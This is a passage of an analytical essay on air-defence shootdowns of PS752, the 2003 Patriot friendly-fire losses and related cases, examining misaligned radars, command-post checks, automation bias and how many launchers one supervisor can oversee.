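The direction error made the airliner seem to come from the wrong direction. A radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, and the system adds the vehicle's own heading to get a compass bearing. If the heading is wrong, every bearing on the display is wrong by the same amount. Iran put the error at 107 degrees in a July 2020 report and at 105 degrees in its final report. With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft southeast of the Tor, on a bearing of 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, to the southwest. The airport lay to the southeast, and an attack from Iraq would have come from roughly the southwest.

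Experts who advised the Government of Canada said that the error would not have changed the target's apparent speed or vertical movement. PS752 was climbing, which is normal for an airliner after take-off but not for a cruise missile about to strike. The experts could not tell how precisely the Tor showed changes in height, so they could not say how obvious the climb was. They also suggested that the operator had a sector to watch and became fixated on targets in it. Because of the error, a sector that seemed to face Iraq would have faced Tehran.

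Other ways to identify the aircraft might have helped, but each had problems. A Russian IFF interrogator may use a different radio band from an airliner's transponder. The Tor has a television camera, which might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Some countries with older systems mark civil air routes on the radar display by hand, and their crews check the markings with the command level. An airliner following its normal route would have appeared far from the marked route on a display that was 105 degrees out.

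Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps' aerospace force, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timings the operator fired 43 seconds after classifying the target and 20 seconds after trying to report it. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would have covered 5 km in those 20 seconds, a large part of the Tor's range. An operator who believed that an attack was under way therefore had a real reason to fire, despite orders to wait.

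The second missile required another decision. Air-defence crews often fire two missiles in quick succession before checking the result, but this operator apparently saw the first missile fail to destroy the target and fired again 30 seconds after the first launch. The timeline shows no second attempt to reach the command centre. The Tor steers its missiles by sending them instructions from the ground. The Canadian team's experts said the operator could probably have prevented a hit by ending the guidance at any point before impact, but nothing suggests that the operator tried.

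### How Iran and Canada explain the mistake

Iran's final report attributes the attack to a chain of four errors. The Tor was misaligned through human error, its communication with the command centre was faulty, its operator mistook an airliner for a hostile target, and the operator then fired without permission. The operator or the crew made three of these errors. The investigation board considered the military's role outside its remit, so it did not examine the operator's training, supervision or superiors.

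The Canadian government's team thought that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft, and it found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It also found no evidence of a plan to attack an airliner. But the team argued that a working command system would have prevented the attack despite the operator's errors.

The Canadians also doubted several details of Iran's account. A Tor may lose its orientation and need realigning when its crew switches it off for transport on a trailer. A drive of 100 metres would not normally make realignment necessary, and Iran did not explain why it did in this case. Iran's claim that the Tor then spent over an hour on standby is hard to reconcile with the highest level of alert. The Canadians had information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system, which would make inexperience an unlikely explanation.

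The missing message is another weak point. Iran said that the command centre's recordings do not contain it, and the Canadians could not confirm that the operator ever sent it. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. Tehran's military prosecutor said there was no solid evidence of a cyberattack or disruption of the defence network, and the Canadians found no evidence of jamming. They thought overload was more likely, with too many messages either for the network to carry or for the people in the centre to process in time. A general failure should also have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported that it did.

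If overload was the cause, the same alert caused both the overload and the operator's nervousness. A centre that has to approve every attack gets the most requests when many crews see possible threats at once, which is also when crews are least willing to wait for an answer.

Both countries had a stake in the findings. Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was seeking reparations. Iran rejected the Canadian findings, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*. The Canadian account is more useful on command because it covers decisions that Iran's investigators left out. But much of its description of the command centre is inference, since the team had no log of the centre's exchanges with the Tor.

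### Noticing a fault before anyone asks to fire

The main Canadian criticism is that the command level had hours to discover the misalignment. Apart from approving launches, a command post can compare a launcher's reports with its own picture of the sky at any time. This can reveal a faulty launcher long before the crew wants to shoot.

An error of this size should be easy to see. If a launcher reports a target at distance r with a bearing error of δ, the reported position is wrong by

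d = 2 × r × sin(δ/2)

For a target 12 km away, an error of 105 degrees puts the reported position about 19 km from the true one. An ordinary error of one degree would shift it by only about 200 metres. Anyone in the command centre who plotted the Tor's report would have found no aircraft at the reported position, but would have seen an airliner at the same distance and height in another direction. A single mismatch might mean that the launcher had found something the centre's radars had missed. If the next aircraft showed the same mismatch, the launcher's alignment would be the most likely cause.

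The number of chances the centre had to notice the fault depends on which parts of Iran's account are true. Nine airliners left the airport that morning before PS752. If the Tor was misaligned from its arrival at midnight and operating throughout, all nine could have revealed the fault. If the error began with the move at 04:54 and the crew switched the radar on immediately, four could have. If the radar was off until 06:07, as Iran's claim about standby seems to imply, none could have, because no other airliner took off between then and PS752.

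The Government of Canada judged that the Tor was probably operating soon after the move, and concluded that the command level very likely missed numerous opportunities to notice the misalignment. That is a sensible reading of what a unit on high alert would do, but the team's own experts conceded that a standby mode with the radar off would have made the misalignment harder to notice. The team also assumed that the operator reported earlier departures in the same way as PS752. The operator may have recognised some of them without help, or the Tor may have sent its tracks to the centre automatically.

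Iran could settle most of this by releasing the command centre's recordings, which should show whether the Tor's crew asked about earlier flights, and the data from the Tor's own recorders. The Canadians said Iran had not given access to those recorders. Until Iran releases this evidence, it is likely but unproven that the centre missed repeated warnings. It is much harder to dispute that nobody at the centre checked the alignment of a launcher beside an international airport before letting it operate. Even by Iran's account, the crew had been operating the Tor for more than seven minutes before firing.

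A check of this kind is less vulnerable to a sudden loss of communications than a request for permission. The operator's report at 06:14:19 needed a working link and an answer within seconds. The centre could have found the misalignment with one good exchange at any point after the error arose. If the link had failed after that, the crew would at least have had a correct display.

The launcher crew that shot down MH17 had nobody to check their radar picture against a second one, which could have revealed a misaligned TELAR. There is no evidence that theirs was misaligned.

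### Permission and information

Iran and Canada agree that the Tor's operator had no right to fire alone, but it is less clear who could authorize a launch. Most armed forces let lower levels approve attacks during periods of high threat, and the Government of Canada thought it likely that Iran had done so that night. Iran insists that it never gave individual operators the right to order a launch. Both can be true if Iran delegated the decision to the level immediately above the Tor. Canada could not determine where the command centre sat in the Guard Corps' hierarchy or whether it was a battery command post, so it could not say exactly who held the authority.

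Hajizadeh's statements make the rule look less strict. He described units with "fingers … hovering over buttons to fire" and an operator who had ten seconds to decide whether to shoot. If permission was always necessary, the only correct choice after the call failed was to hold fire. Hajizadeh may have been describing the pressure on the crew rather than their orders, or crews may have come to believe they could act alone in an emergency, whatever the written rule was.

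In either case, the hold was procedural, so the crew could launch without an answer from the centre, and did so twice. Iran's account also omits the others in the vehicle. A Tor's crew normally includes a commander as well as an operator, and nobody has explained whether the commander agreed, objected or gave the order.

The Iranian military had information about PS752. A civil-military office in Tehran received the flight's request to start its engines, and the pilots got their clearance at 05:55, almost 20 minutes before the first launch. According to Iran, the same office also had the civil radar data. The Canadians could not find out whether any of this reached the Tor or its command centre.

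Military approval of departures was the only protective measure that applied to PS752. Its stated purpose was to help the air defences recognise civil flights, so it could work only if the information reached the launchers. Closing the airspace would not have depended on any message reaching them. Iran had rated the danger to flights leaving the airport as low, but it rated the danger on four air routes near the Iraqi border as high and stopped using them at about 05:15. At 03:40 the US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace because of the risk of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on the regulator's distribution list.

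A command post might not have prevented the attack on MH17. The separatists were at war with the country that controlled the airspace, and nothing in the court's findings suggests that they had access to its flight data. A search radar and a command post would have given them more time to watch MH17, but without civil flight data they could still have mistaken it for a transport aircraft and approved the attack. The remedies the European Court named, telling Ukraine about the launcher or keeping airliners away from it, would have been more reliable.

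The people who sent the TELAR to Pervomaiskyi without a command post made the decisive mistake hours before the launch. In Tehran, if Iran's account is right, there was a command centre and the operator tried to contact it. Several people could still have prevented the attack that morning by checking the Tor's alignment, passing on the flight data or waiting for an answer.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

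A more recent case may belong with these two, but investigators have not established enough to be sure. On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, was damaged in Russian airspace and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Three days later, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace and said that air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around Grozny (Fortune, 2024).

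Kazakhstan leads the investigation into the Azerbaijan Airlines crash. According to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, investigators found that parts of a warhead presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish the warhead's origin. They therefore cannot have shown who ordered its launch. The commission had not yet issued its final conclusions when The Astana Times published *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*.

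Russia has since gone further than the interim findings. *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), issued by Russia and Azerbaijan on 15 April 2026, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air-defence system in Russian airspace and announces a settlement that includes compensation. "Unintended operation" could mean that the system fired when nobody wanted it to, or that a crew fired deliberately at what they took for a drone.

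Leaked material points to a deliberate launch. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval published a letter that bears a Russian captain's signature and describes two orders to fire. In an audio clip, a man gives matching coordinates and shouts "Fire!", then calls for a second shot after a report that the first had missed, according to European Pravda's *Plane crash near Aktau* (2025). The journalists could not authenticate the letter, though they considered the recordings fairly credible. *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) adds that the leak mentions technical deficiencies in the communications equipment. If the material is genuine, somebody ordered both shots, and poor communications may have played a part, as in Tehran. But it would not show whether the orders came from an officer at a command post with a wider view of the sky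 or from a launcher's commander acting alone.

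## Can a crew be present and still not decide?

The crews that shot down MH17 and PS752 lacked information, but they apparently chose their targets themselves. When an air-defence system is in automatic mode, a computer selects the target and launches the missile unless a person intervenes. The operators can be at their consoles, in contact with headquarters, and never decide to attack the aircraft that their battery shoots down. The best-documented cases involve the American Patriot system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

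### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air. The battery's computer sorts them into aircraft and several kinds of missile, and shows each as a symbol on a screen. Two operators work in the control station, the only place in the battery where people take a direct part in an attack.

In manual mode, the operators manage the engagement and order the launch. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does more of the preparation, but the battery won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) names only the semi-automatic and automatic modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, so his omission of the manual mode that trade publications list may mean it matters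 little in practice.

The choice of mode matters most when the operators are unsure, because hesitation prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer did almost everything else. That was reasonable for a weapon meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. Hawley took part in early studies which suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, partly because operators had few chances to influence the computer's choices. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

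Upgrades from 1988 on allowed the Patriot to attack short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used its automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for people to take part in every step.

Less is certain about the Russian systems. The Tor-M1 has a manual and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, according to a Kyiv Post article cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*, it scans the sky and targets everything that its IFF does not recognise as friendly. "Targets" could mean that it fires, or only that it locks on and waits for the operator. The study also includes the Pantsir-S1, a vehicle with guns and missiles, among the systems that can react within seconds in automatic mode. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who wrote the study, took some of their information on Russian weapons from sales material and press reports,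 which describe what a system can do but seldom how crews use it.

### What a person can do in six to ten seconds

Bode and Watts collected published reaction times, which run from the detection or identification of a target to the attack.

| System | Reported reaction time | Distance flown in that time at 250 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pantsir-S1 | About 6 seconds | 1.5 km |
| Tor-M1 | 8 seconds | 2 km |
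| S-400 | 9 to 10 seconds | 2.3 to 2.5 km |

An operator who is already looking at the right symbol can press a button to stop the launch within six seconds, but has hardly any time to find out whether to press it. Even a fast search radar like the Osa's provides only about three new readings in those six seconds. Asking a command post takes longer, and the answer may not come in time, as happened in Tehran.

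Some targets leave a crew only seconds to decide. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second that appears 15 km away will arrive in 15 seconds. If the defending system takes six seconds to react, its own missile has nine seconds to reach the target. If an operator takes another ten seconds to think, the attacking missile hits before the defenders have fired.

A reaction time is the shortest time the equipment needs, and many targets allow much longer. After classifying PS752 as a threat, the operator in Tehran took more than five times the Tor's reported minimum to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Bode and Watts use reaction time as an indirect measure of how much control people have. This measure works well for a fast missile at close range, but it explains little about these two shootdowns, where the operators had time to wait.

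### The British Tornado

At 02:48 Kuwaiti time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. Some accounts date the attack to 22 March, which is correct in Greenwich Mean Time (23:48). The Royal Air Force gives both times. Bode and Watts's date of 24 March is wrong.

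The official account is *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was about 5,500 metres up. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query brought no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. FlightGlobal puts the range at 25 km.

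The computer had classified the aircraft by its flight path and its failure to answer IFF. Its criteria covered the many anti-radar missiles in use around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted part had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery's equipment did not have the codes for it. Those codes might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power, but the inquiry still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

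The battery was also working without its usual links because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this autonomous operation, using the term as air-defence officers do. The inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

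The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, a missile would have been heading for their own radar, and waiting would have been dangerous. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than concentrating on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms.

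It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody gave the order. Bode and Watts say that US forces used the Patriot in automatic mode during the war, and Hawley implies that batteries were already using that mode before the Tornado was lost. If the computer fired the missile, the crew had a minute in which to stop it.

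In either mode, the crew had no independent evidence of what the target was. The lack of an IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying the target, so the IFF query was not an independent check. The same fault in the Tornado therefore caused the computer to misclassify the aircraft and then seemed to confirm the classification.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The computers could keep selecting targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

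This arrangement failed on 2 April. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying an F/A-18C near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. UPI (2003) reported that White had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

In Hawley's account of events on the ground, electromagnetic interference affected the radar, and the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare for an attack, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target. It found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft instead.

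The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Nobody had decided to attack when he decided to prepare the launchers. The standby setting prevented launches, but the step that prepared a launcher also released its missile. Separate controls would have let him prepare the launchers without firing.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a slightly different account, based on US Central Command's findings. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, whereas in Hawley's account the operators were reacting to a false track, not to the aircraft itself.

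*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, gives a technical explanation that may reconcile the two. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. If White's aircraft set off the false track in this way, the agreement between the three sites was weak evidence of a missile, because their radars could interfere with one another and their mistakes were therefore not independent.

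An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what their training taught them to do. The Air Force responded by requiring its own approval for every Patriot launch.

On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* counts this case among three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. The usual figure of two in 11, or 18 per cent, is the better measure of the Patriot's errors because no Patriot fired at the F-16. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

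### Why crews trust the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Hawley traces the Patriot crews' trust in automation to the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army concluded that automatic mode had worked. The Patriot's success was disputed even then. According to Bode and Watts, the official figures were that the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall share below 9 per cent.

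The Army then cut its operators' training and used less experienced crews. Bode and Watts note that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the Tornado case. Hawley had warned about the risks of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that he had predicted everything that happened.

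Watching an automated system is harder than it looks. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who only monitor a system lose track of the situation, are slower to notice problems, and get less practice at the work they have to take over.

US rules require "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the term. Hawley says developers and users consider the rule satisfied even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining power as a veto, a term they take from the writer Peter W. Singer. They say operators have only a few seconds to use it.

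A veto is useful only to an operator who has some reason to doubt the computer. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, but they had poor communications and little training in false alarms. *Machine Failing* puts most of the blame on the Patriot's development. Prewar tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radar missiles, but the developers had not corrected the fault and the Army had not included it in operators' training. According to the article, more experienced crews probably could not have reduced the danger much, because they would still have had little time and information.

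The British inquiry gives more reason for optimism about training. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew that knew about this fault would have had grounds to wait, even without new equipment. Better training would have helped less with the false track that led to White's death, because the tactical director did not realise his order would cause a launch. A clear warning on his display might have prevented that mistake.

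Experiments suggest that people who know a little about AI can trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew somewhat more tended to rely on it too much, though this levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers respond in the same way, a short course that presents a system as reliable could do more harm than good. But the participants were members of the public who were not under attack, so the result is only indirect evidence about a Patriot crew.

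Crews can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring equipment that is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

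By one account, the display contributed to the error. The computer had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. *Machine Failing* argues that the system should at least have alerted the operator to the change. It also mentions that the crew may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

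The frigate USS Sides received the same data as the Vincennes over a link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Sides had no Aegis system and its crew had a different display, but it shows that people can correctly interpret data that others have misread. The Vincennes' crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, which was more time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had.

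### Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems

The Patriot might be an unusually bad case. To find out how common such automation is, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, including the Buk-M2, Tor-M1, Pantsir-S1 and Patriot. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect ships or bases, another 11 defend wider areas, and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles.

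For each system, the researchers recorded its users, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they added its reaction time and the number of targets it can track and attack at once. They then examined the Patriot cases and the shooting down of MH17, PS752 and Iran Air flight 655 in detail.

Bode and Watts concluded that successive upgrades had gradually moved work from people to computers. For example, a recent update to the Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun system, helped it detect and change targets faster, partly through new algorithms. No single upgrade removed the operators, but over time their work shrank to supervision, while the systems they supervised became more complex. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly debating it. In their view, a person who formally approves an attack may have no meaningful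 control over it.

Some upgrades can help the operator. Bode and Watts also describe a new infrared camera for the Crotale, a French short-range system. According to its manufacturer, the camera lets the crew see what kind of object the radar has found. That is a sales claim, but such a camera would give the crew evidence that doesn't come from the radar.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the equipment can do than of how people use it. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and could not observe the systems in use. The sources also use "autonomous" in different senses. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so crews may run a system with an automatic mode mostly in manual without outsiders knowing. Bode and Watts call the entries indicative rather than definite.

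Their choice of cases also limits their findings. They deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners, and their detailed studies all concern failures. These cases can show how human control breaks down, but not how often. Estimating how often would require records of the attacks that operators correctly stopped, which armed forces seldom publish.

Bode and Watts are also cautious about MH17 and PS752. They say it is uncertain exactly how much control humans had over the Buk, and that it may have been in an automatic or semi-automatic mode. One expert they quote says that everything is automatic once the launch starts, but this describes the missile's guidance and doesn't establish who chose the target.

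They don't know which mode the Tor in Tehran was in either, though they think Iran's explanation points to manual. An airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused the two, but a frightened operator might have. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the Tor's automatic mode uses sensible criteria to select targets. If that mode really targets everything without a friendly IFF reply, it could have targeted PS752 without misidentifying it as a cruise missile.

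### The case for automation

The strongest reason to automate is that missiles can arrive faster than people can judge them. An operator who needs ten seconds for each target can judge six in a minute. If 20 arrive in that minute, 14 get through without anyone having considered them. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can keep it from acting when it should.

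A failure to fire can be as deadly as a mistaken launch. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. By contrast, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that in 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

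Automation, like the TELAR's IFF, can be safe in one war and dangerous in another. In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The share of attacks that hit real enemies is roughly

P = m / (m + s × f)

where m is the number of enemy missiles, s the number of friendly sorties, and f the chance that a sortie leads to a mistaken attack. The formula assumes that the battery attacks every enemy missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties make f about one in 20,500, which sounds very safe. But with only nine enemy missiles, P is 9/11, or 82 per cent. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and the error rate had stayed the same, P would have been more than 99 per cent.

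This is a simplification, because not every sortie passed near a Patriot and a heavier attack might have caused more false tracks. Still, it explains how a battery designed for a large missile attack could be poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. The Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

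It also found weaknesses that more operator control alone would not fix. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data did not flow reliably between the Patriot and other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Operators with more authority but the same poor information might have approved the same launches.

Automating attacks on ballistic missiles and leaving aircraft to people protects aircraft only if the computer identifies its targets correctly. According to Hawley, the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles on the day White's F/A-18 was shot down. The false track looked like a ballistic missile, so the restriction did not protect him.

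Supporters also argue that automation reduces human error. On the Vincennes, a computer acting on its own data would not have mistaken a climbing aircraft for a descending one. But Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to judge that. A fully automatic ship would still have needed a rule for deciding whether the airliner was hostile, and with a bad rule it could also have shot the airliner down.

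The people who write those rules can make mistakes too. Developers chose the overly broad criteria for anti-radar missiles long before the Tornado took off. An operator's mistake may affect only one engagement, while a software mistake can affect every battery that uses the software. But developers can fix a known software fault everywhere, and it is much harder to prevent errors by tired or frightened crews.

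In December 2024 the US cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. Both people aboard the downed jet ejected safely, according to Fabey in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators blamed several mistakes in quick succession, along with hurried training and equipment failures that had gone on for a long time.

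After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and increased oversight of launch decisions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened crew training, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

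## How many launchers can one command post supervise, and how much does its check add?

Span of control is the number of systems one supervisor can oversee while still judging each decision. A Buk command post supervises six TELARs, and in central mode its crew has to choose targets for all of them and authorise each launch. A working data link makes this possible, but whether the crew really judges each attack depends on how much time they have and whether they know anything the launcher's crew doesn't.

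### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person needs for each intervention. The fan-out is then

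F = N / I + 1

where N is the neglect time and I the interaction effort. The extra one is the robot that the person is dealing with while the others run.

Suppose that an officer can safely leave a launcher alone for 40 seconds and needs 20 seconds to deal with it. The fan-out is three, because the officer can attend to each launcher in turn and get back to the first just as its 40 seconds run out. With six launchers, a full round takes 120 seconds, so each launcher goes unattended for 100 seconds, long enough for an aircraft travelling at 250 metres per second to cover 25 km. To keep up with six, the officer would have to finish each intervention in eight seconds.

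A Buk command post has a crew of six, so two officers could take three launchers each if the rest of the crew can spare them. But the formula overestimates how many launchers an officer can supervise, for several reasons. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises as a person takes on more robots, because the person has to remember more about what each one is doing. If every additional launcher adds four seconds to each intervention, the officer in the example needs 28 seconds per launcher when supervising three. A round then takes 84 seconds, but each launcher needs attention again after 68, so the officer can manage only two.

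People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its supervisor thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, overestimated that number. The robot's ability set only an upper limit, and the actual number fell further below that limit as the supervisor's estimate became less accurate.

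The right neglect time for an armed launcher is not obvious. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. A TELAR's crew can search, track and fire for a long time without one, but a command post can safely ignore them for a much shorter time, only until they find an aircraft and want to fire. Neglecting the simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example only wastes time, because the robot stops and waits when it reaches an obstacle. A neglected launcher crew may also stop and wait, or it may attack the wrong aircraft.

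The formula also uses averages, but requests to fire tend to come in bursts. If all six crews in the example report a target at once, the first gets an answer after 20 seconds and the last after two minutes. The Tor operator in Tehran fired 20 seconds after trying to report, so only the first crew in this queue would have had an answer by then. An officer may therefore have too many launchers to supervise even if he or she is idle for most of the night.

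### Trials with one person and many robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset sent ground robots and small drones through a mock town to gather information and find a target.

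An algorithm used data from wearable sensors to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The figure is approximate because the researchers had developed the algorithm's models for another task, simulated supervision of a remotely piloted aircraft. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to develop the system.

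By the fan-out formula, a person who spends 20 seconds on each of 100 robots has to leave each one alone for 33 minutes. The OFFSET commanders avoided this by dealing mostly with groups. They loaded a plan the team had prepared and triggered its phases, or chose a tactic such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable vehicles nearby. In an Oregon State University account of the trials, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

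Grouping helps much less with approving attacks. A command post can tell six launchers to hold fire with a single order, but if they are tracking six different aircraft, somebody has to identify each one. In the OFFSET exercises, the organisers made identification easy by using printed tags to stand for enemies, civilians and explosive devices. When a robot's camera read a tag, the system looked up its meaning in a table, so the commander never had to work out whether an unlabelled object was a civilian.

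The claim about a single human also depends on who counts as a supervisor. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan but left direct command of the swarm to the operator. The others looked after the robots' condition and the work in the field. Adams and colleagues had one person in command, but other people changed the drones' batteries during missions.

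More recent experiments have tested how changes in the size of the group affect operators. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight, people did worse than when its size stayed the same. After small reductions, they often reported a higher workload than the new number of drones would normally cause.

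A command post may face the same kind of jump when a raid begins and its screen fills with aircraft. But Hunt and colleagues tested online volunteers, and they acknowledge that software could often do the volunteers' task. They also consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for every situation, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

These trials are good evidence that one person can direct many machines whose tasks can be grouped. We can infer little from them about how many attacks an officer can judge, because no participant had to decide whether to fire at something unidentified.

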